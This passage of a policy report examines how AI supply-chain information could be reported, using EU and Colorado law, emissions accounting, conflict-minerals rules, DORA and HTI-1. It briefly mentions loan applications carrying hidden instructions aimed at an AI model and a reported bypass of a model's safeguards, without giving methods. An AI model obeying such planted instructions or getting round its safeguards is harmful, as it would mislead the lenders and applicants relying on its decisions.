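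The other law is the due diligence directive, which makes very large companies look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations and those of their business partners. Its thresholds have risen from 1,000 employees and €450m in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5bn, and companies have until July 2029 to comply. They must first work out where harm is most likely, using information reasonably available to them, generally without questioning their partners. After that they may ask partners only for information they need, and may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only when they can't reasonably get the information another way. They can also rely on shared industry schemes, which the directive recommends for avoiding duplicate requests.

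The directive justifies the higher thresholds partly by citing a report on European competitiveness that called both sets of rules "a major source of regulatory burden". It also argues that the largest companies have the most influence over their value chains and the most money to spend on checking them. It limits questions to reduce what it calls the "trickle-down effect" on smaller firms, but gives no figures for what the questions cost anyone. The EU's retreat is therefore good evidence that a cascading duty can become politically unsustainable, but weaker evidence that the costs exceeded the benefits.

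The cap on reporting requests doesn't limit what a bank can ask about AI for its own risk management. A legislature that wanted a similar cap for AI would need a different measure of size. A cap of 1,000 employees would rightly protect a five-person vendor from long questionnaires, but a 300-person company whose model is used by thousands of firms could also refuse the most important questions. A cap based on the number of customers, or one that excludes model makers, would be more sensible.

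The directive's treatment of trade secrets would transfer more easily. A reporting company may leave out a trade secret if it discloses that it has used the exemption and reconsiders the decision each time it reports. Readers then know that something is missing, which they often can't tell from a supplier's marketing documents.

### What Colorado kept and what it cut

Of the examples here, Colorado has come closest to writing this position into law, though it first passed a more demanding act. That act, from 2024, would have required developers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers a set of documents. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* lists their contents as foreseeable uses, known harmful uses, summaries of training data, known risks of discrimination and the system's limitations. Developers would also have had to publish an inventory of uses, and to tell deployers and the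 state attorney general about discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them.

Colorado's original AI Act was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The legislature acted after critics said the original duties would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

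| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Deployers' annual impact assessments and risk management programmes | Yes | No |
| Developers' public inventory of uses | Yes | No |
| Developers' reports to the attorney general on discrimination risks | Yes | No |
| Developers' documents for deployers | Yes | Yes, in a shorter form |
| Notices to people affected by a decision | Yes | Yes |

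The legislature removed most of the duties that would have made firms assess risks or publish them, but kept the duty to pass information from seller to buyer. A developer must still tell each deployer what the product is for, which uses are known to be harmful, what categories of data it was trained on (as far as the developer knows), and its known limitations and risks. The developer must also give notice of significant updates within a reasonable time, and say so if it withholds information that the deployer needs for its own notices. These last two requirements would be particularly useful to a bank.

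The new act also ties liability to control. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. A contract can't make one pay for the other's discrimination unless the developer had supplied its documents and the deployer used the product in a way the developer neither intended nor sold it for. The attorney general enforces the disclosure duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

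A rejected loan applicant can ask the bank for the software's name, version and developer. The bank has to provide only the information the developer has given it, so the statute allows details missing further up the supply chain to be missing from the applicant's answer too.

The attorney general's draft rules, published in August, were meant to close part of that gap. The law blog Byte Back (2026) explains that a developer in the middle of a supply chain would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the documents of any upstream developer whose product it builds into its own, and then pass them down. In effect, this turns Schnurr's chain-based route into a cascading legal duty, though the documents end up in the deployer's files rather than in a public report.

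Business groups have objected to other parts of the rules that look beyond a firm's immediate supplier. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responds for the US Chamber of Commerce to a revised draft of 6 October. The draft would require a deployer to name each source of the personal data behind a decision, and would presume that the deployer knew which sources its vendor had used and which data brokers were behind those sources. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for a deployer with many suppliers, and wants deployers to have to name only whoever supplied the information directly. Crenshaw also objects that the state has published no figures for the cost of compliance.

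EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage. The attorney general held a public hearing on 26 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. According to Crenshaw, the state has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

### The weakest link

A chain of contracts delivers information only if every firm in it passes the information on. The model maker's information reaches the bank through three handovers, first to the cloud firm, then to the vendor and then to the bank. If each handover passes on a given fact four times out of five, the bank receives about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of the facts that start with the model maker. With one more reseller in the chain, the share falls to 41%. These figures are invented, and real firms' lapses wouldn't be independent, but even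 fairly conscientious firms can lose a lot of information between them. The information that does arrive may be a summary of a summary, like the warning about foreign-language documents that replaced the 11% error rate on Greek payslips.

The firms in the middle also have little reason to be thorough. A cloud firm that sells access to a model gains nothing by passing on a list of the model's defects, and may not understand which defects matter to a lender.

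Schnurr's conditions make the problem worse. If only direct suppliers have duties under Article 25, a model maker whose contract is with the cloud firm owes the vendor nothing under that rule. The cloud firm would owe the vendor information, but would have to rely on its own contract to get it from the model maker. Even the cloud firm might have no duty, because its standard contract may not mention loan software and so may not "concern" the high-risk system. The vendor would keep its separate right to the model maker's basic documentation, which need not include test results.

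Schnurr admits that unequal power and knowledge may prevent firms from reaching good agreements, and that voluntary cooperation may fail when a serious incident makes it most necessary. Schnurr therefore thinks regulators may need to provide something beyond contracts, but doesn't settle what. One candidate is Colorado's draft rule for developers in the middle. Another would be a right to bypass a neighbouring firm that doesn't cooperate, so that a vendor who gets no answer from the cloud firm within a month could ask the model maker directly. This would keep the number of agreements low in ordinary cases.

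Suppliers can also leave the chain by disclaiming high-risk uses, much as the maker of a general assistant already can under Article 25. Colorado's act has similar exclusions. A firm doesn't count as a developer if its component ends up in decision-making software without its actual knowledge. A chat assistant falls outside the act if nobody has sold, configured or intended it for important decisions about people and its usage policy forbids that use. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, has asked the state to confirm that a general ban in the terms of service is enough, without monitoring whether customers obey it.

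CCIA's request is partly reasonable, because a company with millions of users can't check what each of them does. But rules like these discourage model makers from asking customers what they are building, because asking may give them duties towards those customers that they would otherwise avoid. Schnurr would deny the exemption to a supplier that knew of the high-risk use and had accepted it. This is a good rule, but somebody would have to prove what the supplier knew. The best witness is the vendor, which would have to admit breaking the supplier's terms.

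Disclaimers would do much less damage if vendors had to obey them. A legislature could ban building a high-risk product on a model whose maker has ruled out that use. Model makers that wanted banks and employers as customers would then have to accept the questions, and could charge for answering them. Schnurr already expects vendors to prefer suppliers who help them comply, and this rule would require them to choose such suppliers. Neither Schnurr's paper nor Colorado's act contains such a rule. Its main risk is that every leading model maker might disclaim high-risk uses at once, leaving lenders with weaker models, but that would mean giving up a large market to avoid some paperwork.

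## Whether safety information can be added up like emissions

A supervisor with emissions reports from thirty banks can add up the tonnes and, after allowing for double counting, learn something about the group as a whole. A duty on AI deployers modelled on Scope 3 would depend on their reports working the same way. The other two positions depend on this much less, because when a model maker documents its product or a vendor warns a bank about an update, somebody reads those facts one at a time. The case for deployer reporting is therefore weakened most if safety information can't be added up.

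### Why tonnes add up and AI risks mostly don't

A tonne of CO2 does the same harm whether it comes from a steelworks in Poland or a taxi in Lima. Companies convert other gases into their CO2 equivalent. A tonne of methane warms the planet about as much as 28 tonnes of CO2 over a century, so companies report it as roughly 28 tonnes. The figure would be about 80 over 20 years, so the conversion depends on the period chosen, but nearly all companies use a century.

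AI has no such conversion, because the harm a model does depends on its use. According to *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, fairness and safety come from how people deploy a model and are not properties of the model itself. The paper gives the example of a developer who trains a model never to produce racist language. This makes a chatbot safer, but may stop the model from finding clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes.

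Safeguards' catch rates can't be added up either. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the loan applications that contain hidden instructions to the model, and loan officers would also catch 90% on their own. Together they let through 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if both miss the same well-disguised applications. Even if the vendor published the filter's rate and the bank published its loan officers' rate, a reader couldn't tell which result to expect.

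Bias, error and misuse have no common unit. People have not agreed on how many wrongly frozen accounts are as bad as one successful fraud. They could agree on weights, as health economists do when they compare illnesses in years of healthy life, but those economists have decades of data on what illnesses do to people.

Even a count of one kind of mistake can mislead when several banks use the same model. Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to three banks, and each bank's software wrongly rejects 2% of them. The banks' reports would add up to 6,000 mistakes, whether or not the systems reject the same people. If the three systems err independently, about one person is rejected by all three. If all three banks use one model that misjudges the same people, 2,000 people are.

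### What carries over from Scope 3

The boundary mostly carries over from emissions accounting. A law can list the uses that count, such as decisions about loans, accounts and jobs, so that every bank counts the same things. Deciding where one AI system ends and another begins is harder. Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported for its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that some firms describe a bought model they have modified as third-party, while others call it internally developed. Certavixx Technologies, which commented on a later FSB draft of recommended practices, wants the unit to be the whole arrangement that makes a decision, including the prompts, tools, permissions, data and human decision points. Without a common unit, it argues, two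 institutions could follow the same practices but apply them to different things. Emissions accountants had similar trouble with joint ventures and leased buildings and solved it by writing rules.

The attribution share is the part of emissions accounting that transfers least well to safety reporting. A lender that provides 20% of a company's finance counts 20% of its emissions. But it would make no sense for a bank that provides 0.1% of a model maker's revenue to report 0.1% of the model's failures, because the bank has all the failures in its own loan decisions and none of those in a hospital's diagnoses. Its share would also shrink as more banks bought the model, so it would report less risk even as the whole sector came to rely on one supplier. Each bank should instead count its own decisions in full.

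Scope 3 accounting can fill gaps in supplier data with estimates based on spending, but this method doesn't transfer well to AI safety. A company can roughly estimate emissions from what it spends on steel, but it can't estimate how many applicants an AI system misjudges from what it spends on the software. Where regulators can't get direct data, the FSB suggests proxies such as patents, job postings and technology budgets, which indicate how much a firm is investing in AI. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, but that number can't be used to estimate how often their systems make mistakes. A cautious assumption about a supplier that doesn't report can still make the bank take more care, but it shouldn't be added to measured error rates as if it were an estimate.

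The data quality score is easy to adapt to AI reporting but easy to misread. In emissions accounting, a lender publishes the score beside the tonnes of emissions it grades. The bank's 2.9 has no such figure beside it. It measures only how well informed the bank is, not how risky its AI is.

Suppose one lender's software wrongly rejects 9% of creditworthy applicants. An outside laboratory has confirmed this and everything else the vendor disclosed, so the lender scores 1, the best grade. Another lender's software wrongly rejects 2%, but its vendor answers no questions, so the lender scores 5. If the second lender switched to the first one's vendor, its score would improve to 1, but it would wrongly reject more than four times as many creditworthy applicants. A law that used such scores should therefore require lenders to report the finding beside the grade, as in "9% wrongly rejected, grade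 1".

Companies usually measure progress on emissions against their emissions in a base year, which they recalculate if they buy another business or change their method significantly. A supplier may replace an AI model several times in one year, so a base test would be more useful than a base year. The bank could run each new version of the software on the same set of past applications. It would have to update the set as its customers changed, and keep it from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the software to pass.

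Assurance carries over from emissions accounting in part. An auditor can check that a laboratory ran a particular test on a particular version of a model and got the result it reported, much as an auditor checks fuel bills. But no auditor can certify that the tests found every failure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts to break that model's safeguards before its release, with help from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic called the findings minor and argued that other public models could do the same, while the government thought them serious enough to restrict the model. An auditor could have confirmed both the testing and the bypass without settling how dangerous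 the bypass was.

### Adding up dependence on one model

One useful measure that can be added up is dependence, the share of a firm's or a sector's critical decisions that run on one model. A decision that stops when a model disappears counts the same at every bank. In the invented example below, Bank 1 is the bank from earlier, with 200,000 decisions a year and one vendor that won't name its model.

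| Model behind the decision | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | All three | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (American) | 120,000 | 210,000 | 20,000 | 350,000 | 58% |
| Model Y (European) | 60,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 140,000 | 23% |
| Model Z (American) | 0 | 90,000 | 0 | 90,000 | 15% |
| Not disclosed | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 3% |
| Total | 200,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 | |

Suppose each bank buys from different vendors, with one vendor for each use. The biggest vendor handles 35% of the decisions, so the market looks fairly diversified. Only a supervisor who adds up the reports by model can see that 58% of decisions depend on Model X. The banks must report the number of decisions as well as percentages, because the unweighted average of their shares for Model X (60%, 70% and 20%) is 50%.

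Regulators have proposed counts of this kind. The FSB's non-binding suggestions include the number of financial firms using each popular model, the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or a closely connected group, and the share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) recommends that authorities designate critical AI providers, following the EU's financial resilience law, under which firms keep registers of their technology suppliers. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* calls for model providers to supply customer lists, which would also show where sensitive fields rely too heavily on one model.

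Rough figures already exist for how much financial firms rely on the same AI providers. The FSB cites British surveys in which the three most common model providers made up 44% of all the providers that financial firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports a later international survey in which 69% of respondents, and 76% of those from the industry, relied on OpenAI. Banks.am's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI* (2026) cites data from the firm Evident showing that OpenAI's share of banks' AI uses with a named vendor fell from about half to a third in roughly 18 months.

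One of the last two figures counts firms and the other counts uses, so they don't conflict. A bank that drafts newsletters with OpenAI's model and screens loans with another company's would count as relying on OpenAI. Neither figure reflects how important each use is. The FSB's members find a use's importance hard to assess, and those that try tend to rely on firms' own ratings. British firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material. Fewer than half of the authorities that the FSB surveyed collect monitoring data every year, and none collects it more often.

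The count should also allow for how quickly a bank can switch models. If Bank 2 has tested a replacement for Model X and can start using it within a day, a supervisor might leave out its 210,000 decisions. That leaves 140,000 decisions that would stop, or 23% of the total. The FSB suggests collecting estimates of switching time and cost, but its survey found little sign that authorities examine this in depth.

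Suppliers with different names can still be linked. PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms* summarises a Bloomberg report in which the regulator, Speer, said that model companies, cloud providers and chipmakers were increasingly tied by shareholdings and purchases of computing power. Two models with different owners may therefore depend on the same data centres. In minutes quoted by Raconteur, the Bank of England's AI Consortium also saw concentration mainly in models and computing, where alternatives can be scarce. A register would need a column for the cloud host, and perhaps another for major shareholders.

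Different models can also fail in the same way, for example because their developers trained them on similar data. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that calls this correlation risk and distinguishes it from dependence on a common supplier. The study drew on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and didn't measure how often such failures happen. The FSB says there is still little evidence that shared AI affects markets, though it cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. Counting by model would miss correlation risk, but supervisors could look for it by sending the same invented loan applications to every bank and checking whether the same ones fail.

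### Two models withdrawn on a Friday evening

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order under export control rules that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working (Fortune, 2026). Two days later Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former central banker, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and compared the situation to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

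The withdrawal probably did little damage to banks, because the models had been available for only a few days and customers could go back to older ones. It matters more because it showed how quickly a model can become unavailable. A bank whose suppliers had given it excellent answers about Fable 5, all checked by an outside laboratory, would have lost the model just as suddenly as a bank that had never asked.

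With a register like the one above, a supervisor outside the United States could have worked out that evening which banks would have trouble on Monday. It could also have prepared for a broader order. In the example, 73% of the decisions run on American models, all of which US export controls could reach. The FSB's indicators include exposure to AI services from particular countries.

By 1 July Fable 5 was widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). Fable 5 came back with more safeguards, and requests that trigger its security controls now go to Opus 4.8 (Crosman, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*, 2026). A bank's register would have listed Fable 5 both before and after the restrictions, although an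 older model was now answering some requests. A register should therefore record the date of any significant change as well as the model's name.

### Candidates for a common measure

Money is the obvious candidate, since it already combines very different things in company accounts. Moreira Tomei and colleagues propose valuing an AI investment with the formula

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely the possible returns vary) and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the bank expects €10m from its loan software, with a standard deviation of €4m, and its λ is 0.5. The software is then worth €8m to it.

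Suppose the bank adds a second system with the same figures. If the two run on different models and fail independently, their combined standard deviation is √(4² + 4²), or about €5.7m, and the pair is worth about €17.2m. If both run on one model and always fail together, the standard deviation is €8m and the pair is worth €16m. So even when risk is measured in euros, nobody can total it without knowing which systems share a model. Insurers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a warning from Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that flaws in popular models could cause losses in many industries at once, and that such losses are hard to model with existing methods.

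The formula also leaves out most of what a safety report is for. It counts the firm's own returns, and includes harm to other people only if somebody adds it. For example, a bank that wrongly rejects a good customer loses some interest, but the customer may lose a house. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may overlook regulatory and ethical risks. Because λ varies from firm to firm, the sum of different firms' results would mean little.

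Benchmarks give every model the same test. The FSB suggests using public leaderboards to judge whether one model could replace another, which is sensible. Benchmark scores are much less useful for measuring risk, because benchmark designers have to guess how customers will use the model. A model could do very well on a general reading test and still misread the income on 11% of Greek payslips, as in the earlier example.

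Risk tiers, such as the EU AI Act's high-risk category, sort uses by how much is at stake. They help in deciding which systems to count. But a carefully built credit-scoring system falls into the same tier as a carelessly built one, and a bank with three high-risk systems doesn't necessarily have three times the risk of a bank with one.

Standard evaluation reports are the most promising candidate for safety information that can be added up. For example, every vendor of loan software would run the same tests and present the results in the same format. Results for different harms would stay separate, but a supervisor could add up results for the same harm in the same use. If one bank's software wrongly rejects 3% of 80,000 creditworthy applicants, that is 2,400 wrong rejections. The supervisor could add these to another bank's wrong rejections, though some people will have applied to both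 banks and could be counted twice.

The 3% is hard to obtain, however. A bank sees repayments only from people it lends to, so it doesn't learn which of the applicants its software rejects were creditworthy. It could lend to a small random sample of them and see how many repay, but that would cost money. One test wouldn't be enough either. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* lists eight kinds of evaluation, from benchmarks to incident reports, and finds that no single one covers every concern about fairness.

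### Reporting without a total

Supporters of a reporting duty can reply that disclosures can be useful without being added up. Climate reports have four parts. Three describe who on the board is responsible, how climate change affects the company's strategy and how the company manages the risks. Emissions figures belong to the fourth, on metrics and targets. Partnership on AI uses the same four parts in its draft recommendations and says that many of AI's impacts and risks "are not suited to numeric measurement". It thinks readers often get the most from numbers with an explanation. It also suggests some figures that would need no common unit of risk, such as the percentage of revenue from high-risk uses of AI.

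This reply is largely right. A bank doesn't need a total to decide which vendor to question first, and a supervisor doesn't need one to notice that a model maker refuses to discuss incidents. But a narrative is easy to slant and hard to check. In a climate report, a reader can check a bank's account of its strategy against its financed emissions. An AI report would need some figures for the same purpose, and the best available are the share of decisions that depend on each model and the error rates for each use.

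Without a total for safety, a government couldn't set a target comparable to halving emissions by 2030, and a bank couldn't prove that its AI had become safer overall. An investor with shares in 200 companies would have to compare their reports separately for each use of AI, and few would do that unless the law fixed the format.

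## What happened when laws made firms collect information from suppliers

Any report on AI suppliers depends on the suppliers answering questions. Laws have already made firms collect information from their suppliers about metals, technology contracts, medical software and the handling of personal data. The American law on metals most resembles Scope 3, because it makes a company at the end of a supply chain ask about firms it has never dealt with.

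### Asking phone makers about mines

In 2010 the US Congress passed Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act to reduce the money that armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo made from mining. It ordered the SEC to make listed companies report on their use of tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold from Congo and nine neighbouring countries. Manufacturers use these "conflict minerals" in phones, food cans, car parts and jewellery. Companies filed their first reports in 2014.

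*Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last in a long series of reviews by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes the steps. A company first works out whether it makes, or pays others to make, products that need any of the four metals. If it does, it carries out a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", a good-faith attempt to find out where the metals came from. The SEC doesn't prescribe how to do this. If the inquiry suggests that the metals may have come from the region and weren't recycled, the company must investigate their source and who handled them on the way, which the rule calls due diligence, and file a longer report. It can keep buying the metals whatever it finds.

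GAO estimates that 95% of the companies that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, and that 93% of those used the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, a spreadsheet written by an industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI). A phone maker might send the template to the firm that makes its circuit boards, which sends it to the firm that makes the capacitors, which sends it to its tantalum supplier, until somebody can name the smelter that processed the ore. Each firm then merges the answers it receives and passes them back down the chain. The law binds only the listed company at the end, so the rest of the process depends on commercial pressure and the shared template.

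The early results were poor. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed every report that more than 1,300 companies had submitted. Four in five companies said they couldn't determine which country their metals came from, and 1% could certify their products conflict-free beyond reasonable doubt. The Journalist's Resource's summary of the study, *Conflict minerals and firms’ ignorance over their supply chains*, puts the share that couldn't determine the country at 77% for 2014 and 79% for 2015, so companies did no better in the second year. Many companies had made little effort to trace their metals. According to Global Witness and Amnesty International's *Digging for Transparency* (2017), about 85% of those in the first round hadn't contacted the smelters or refiners that processed them.

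GAO kept sampling the filings for another eight years. The right-hand column below uses its *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) for 2015, *Conflict Minerals* (2021) for 2020, its *Conflict Minerals* review of the 2022 filings, and its 2024 review for 2023.

| Year of filing | All filers: reached a preliminary view on origin | Filers that did due diligence: still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49% | 67% |
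| 2020 | 58% | 44% |
| 2022 | 51% | 53% |
| 2023 | 63% | 62% |

Each estimate can be off by as much as 10 percentage points, so some of the change is chance. But after ten years, most companies that investigated still couldn't say where their metals came from. The middle column improved mainly because more companies concluded that their metals might have come from the region, without knowing whether they did.

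Congress cared most about whether the metals had financed armed groups. About 97% of the companies that did due diligence in 2015 couldn't tell, and about 85% couldn't in 2023. All of those that could tell in 2023 reported that their metals hadn't. Some companies may have found and dropped a bad source before filing. Others may have written "could not determine" because it seemed the safest answer. Companies would face the same temptation under an AI law, which is another reason to make a cautious assumption when an answer is missing.

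### Why the answers didn't arrive

Kim and Davis thought the companies were being honest. As The Journalist's Resource reports, they concluded that a firm can't be reasonably certain about processes "three or more steps removed" from it. Companies with more suppliers did worse, and spending more on the checks made no measurable difference. The bank in the lending example is two or three steps from its model maker, which is about the distance at which manufacturers lost track of their supply chains. However, the bank's chain has far fewer branches than that of a manufacturer, which may have a thousand suppliers.

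Many companies reported that their suppliers had no legal duty to answer. Of the companies that surveyed suppliers for their 2023 filings, 42% told the SEC that some hadn't replied. Donaldson, an American filter maker, had 1,081 suppliers to ask that year and heard from 63%, up from 60% the year before.

GAO estimates that 43% of companies had also received incomplete or inaccurate replies from suppliers. A supplier often sends one answer covering everything it sells, so the buyer gets a list of smelters that may have had nothing to do with the part it bought. An AI vendor with several products could easily do the same by sending a bank the model maker's general documents without saying which model the loan software uses.

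The law also became weaker. In 2014 an appeals court upheld most of the rule but ruled that making companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech. An American AI law that made a bank declare its software unproven might face the same objection, but a duty to list suppliers and test results would probably be safer. In 2017 SEC staff said they wouldn't recommend enforcement against companies that skipped the due diligence report, and Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that this relief still applies. Companies must still make the country-of-origin inquiry and file the result.

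The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022 before rising slightly. Mergers explain part of the fall, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies don't expect to be punished. The SEC had originally estimated that about 6,000 firms might be affected.

### Auditing the smelters once for everybody

Ore from many mines is melted together, and afterwards nobody can tell from the metal where it was mined. Smelters and refiners are therefore the best place to check, and there are only a few hundred worldwide. GAO calls them a "choke point". RMI sensibly chose to audit each one on behalf of all its customers.

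*The Responsible Minerals Initiative* (Gabos 2026), a presentation by one of RMI's managers, describes the audit. Independent auditors walk through the smelter, interview managers, read documents, check a sample of transactions and verify countries of origin. RMI then publishes a list of the smelters that passed and helps the others correct their faults. A phone maker can compare the smelter names in its suppliers' templates with this list instead of judging smelters it has never visited. In 2023, about 79% of filers used audit data of this kind.

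Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, measured how far the audits spread. Among companies that published enough detail, the average share of smelters with a certificate rose from 44.6% in 2014 to 81.9% in 2018. Once a smelter was certified, about 23 more companies listed it in their reports. Baik and colleagues interpret this as a sign of higher demand for its metal, which may be right, but a company can list a smelter without buying its metal, particularly when suppliers report every smelter they use for any customer. Fewer than half of the companies named their smelters, and those with good results were probably more willing to. The rise is still large enough that some of it must be real, though researchers disagree about whether it reduced the fighting in Congo.

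Colgate-Palmolive (2026) shows what a diligent company can learn by using both tools. All the suppliers it surveyed replied. Of the smelters they named, 67% had passed the audit or agreed to take it, and 33% had done neither. This gave the company information it could act on for each smelter, which the country-of-origin question rarely did.

Companies learned much more about their smelters, but the share that could name a country of origin hardly improved because smelters treat their sources as trade secrets. Some audit programmes publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they cover, and others rate a smelter's sources as high or low risk without naming them. Buyers learn that someone competent has checked the smelter, but not where its tin came from. For most buyers, knowing about the check is probably more useful than knowing the country of origin.

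The audits have their own weaknesses. Smelters rely largely on paperwork about where ore came from, and GAO warned in 2016 that people could forge it. Smugglers have since used genuine tags from tracing schemes to pass off illicit ore as legal. Some smelters have left the audit programmes, arguing that the SEC's rule doesn't cover many of their direct customers. In April 2026 Human Rights Watch and eight other groups asked RMI to consider more disclosure in Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Responsible Minerals Initiative Re. Advancing Transparency* (2026). They pointed out that London's gold market now makes refiners name their suppliers in high-risk places.

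Government checks on the audits have been weak. Congress told the Commerce Department to assess the audits that a few companies commission of their own due diligence, which are separate from the smelter audits. Only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 included one. Officials said in 2016 that they lacked the expertise to assess them, and the department reported in February 2026 that it had taken no further action on GAO's recommendation to plan the work. The EU, but not the US, has examined the smelter scheme. RMI applied for recognition in 2019, and the European Commission (2025) granted it six years later but said that each importer remains responsible for its own checks.

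### Europe's register of technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires firms to report simpler facts. Every bank, insurer and investment firm it covers must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical function, the register must also list the subcontractors that underpin the service. The firm records who supplies what, from which country, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. National supervisors collect the registers every year and pass them to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets.

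The authorities held a rehearsal in 2024 with 1,039 firms, according to PostTrade 360's *ESAs quality in registers of information under DORA not out of reach*. Of the 947 registers that were good enough to analyse, only 6.5% passed every check, and missing mandatory information made up 86% of the errors. The results look much better in Vixio's *EU Authorities Signal DORA Reporting Progress On Track*, which reports 235,000 failed checks across more than 9 million data points, or about 2.5%.

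Both figures are right. The average register had roughly 9,500 entries and 250 failures, so nearly all registers contained at least one mistake. Half of the faulty registers failed fewer than five kinds of check, which suggests that many errors were the same blank repeated down a column. Firms could also submit partial registers in the rehearsal, but they can't now. *The ESAs’ Dry Run exercise shows the goal of reporting of registers* (2024), from the securities authority ESMA, judged the quality to be in line with expectations.

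The supervisors don't seem to have published a comparable failure rate for the official rounds. In *DORA Register of Information* (2025), AFME, a trade body for large banks, named the register among its members' hardest tasks under the law because it has many fields and serves several purposes. Seven months later, the compliance vendor Identigate wrote in *DORA Register 2026* (2026) that regulators spent much of early April asking firms for corrections. So firms were still making mistakes in the second official round, even though they mostly fill in the register by copying facts from contracts they have signed.

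The supervisors could still use the data to find the suppliers on which the financial system depends most. They combined the national registers and, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers as critical. An EU supervisor can now demand documents from these companies, inspect them, recommend changes and impose daily penalties on any that refuse to cooperate. Many thousands of firms reported, but the list is short enough for a few officials to supervise properly. Pillsbury (2026), summarising the authorities' first report on incidents, attributes nearly a third of the major incidents to third parties.

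The 19 include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with software, telecoms and data-centre companies. They don't include OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral or any other company whose main business is making AI models. If a bank uses a model through its cloud contract, the register may list only the cloud firm, and the form's service types include cloud software and data analysis but not AI models. The bank from the lending example should list its loan vendor and could list the model maker as a subcontractor. It wouldn't have to record the model's name or version, and the form has no field for how often the software is wrong.

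### Software that had to explain its predictions

American hospitals keep patients' records in software that the government certifies, and Medicare's payment rules encourage them to use certified products. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule, HTI-1, requiring the software's vendors to supply 31 facts about each predictive tool they provided with it. For a tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, these include its purpose, the uses the vendor cautions against, its training data, its measured accuracy and fairness, and the schedule for updating it. Certified products had to comply from January 2025.

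This rule is closer to what an AI duty would require than anything in the minerals or banking laws, because it concerns how the software behaves. The vendor has to supply the description, so the hospital doesn't have to request it, and a doctor can open it inside the record system. The vendor may mark some items as unavailable, such as tests on outside patients, but readers can at least see what is missing.

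The department first proposed that the duty also cover other companies' predictive tools that merely connected to a record vendor's product. After objections, it limited the HTI-1 duty to tools that the vendor itself supplies. If the vendor bundles another company's sepsis tool into its product, the vendor must provide the facts about that tool. If the hospital buys the same tool separately, the vendor only has to provide somewhere to enter the facts, which the hospital must get from the tool's maker.

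In December 2025, less than a year after the first obligation began, the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a broad reduction in its certification rules. The proposal doesn't itself withdraw them, but vendors have little reason to build a good system for collecting facts from other companies when the regulator has proposed to stop asking for those facts.

### Contract terms that pass up the chain

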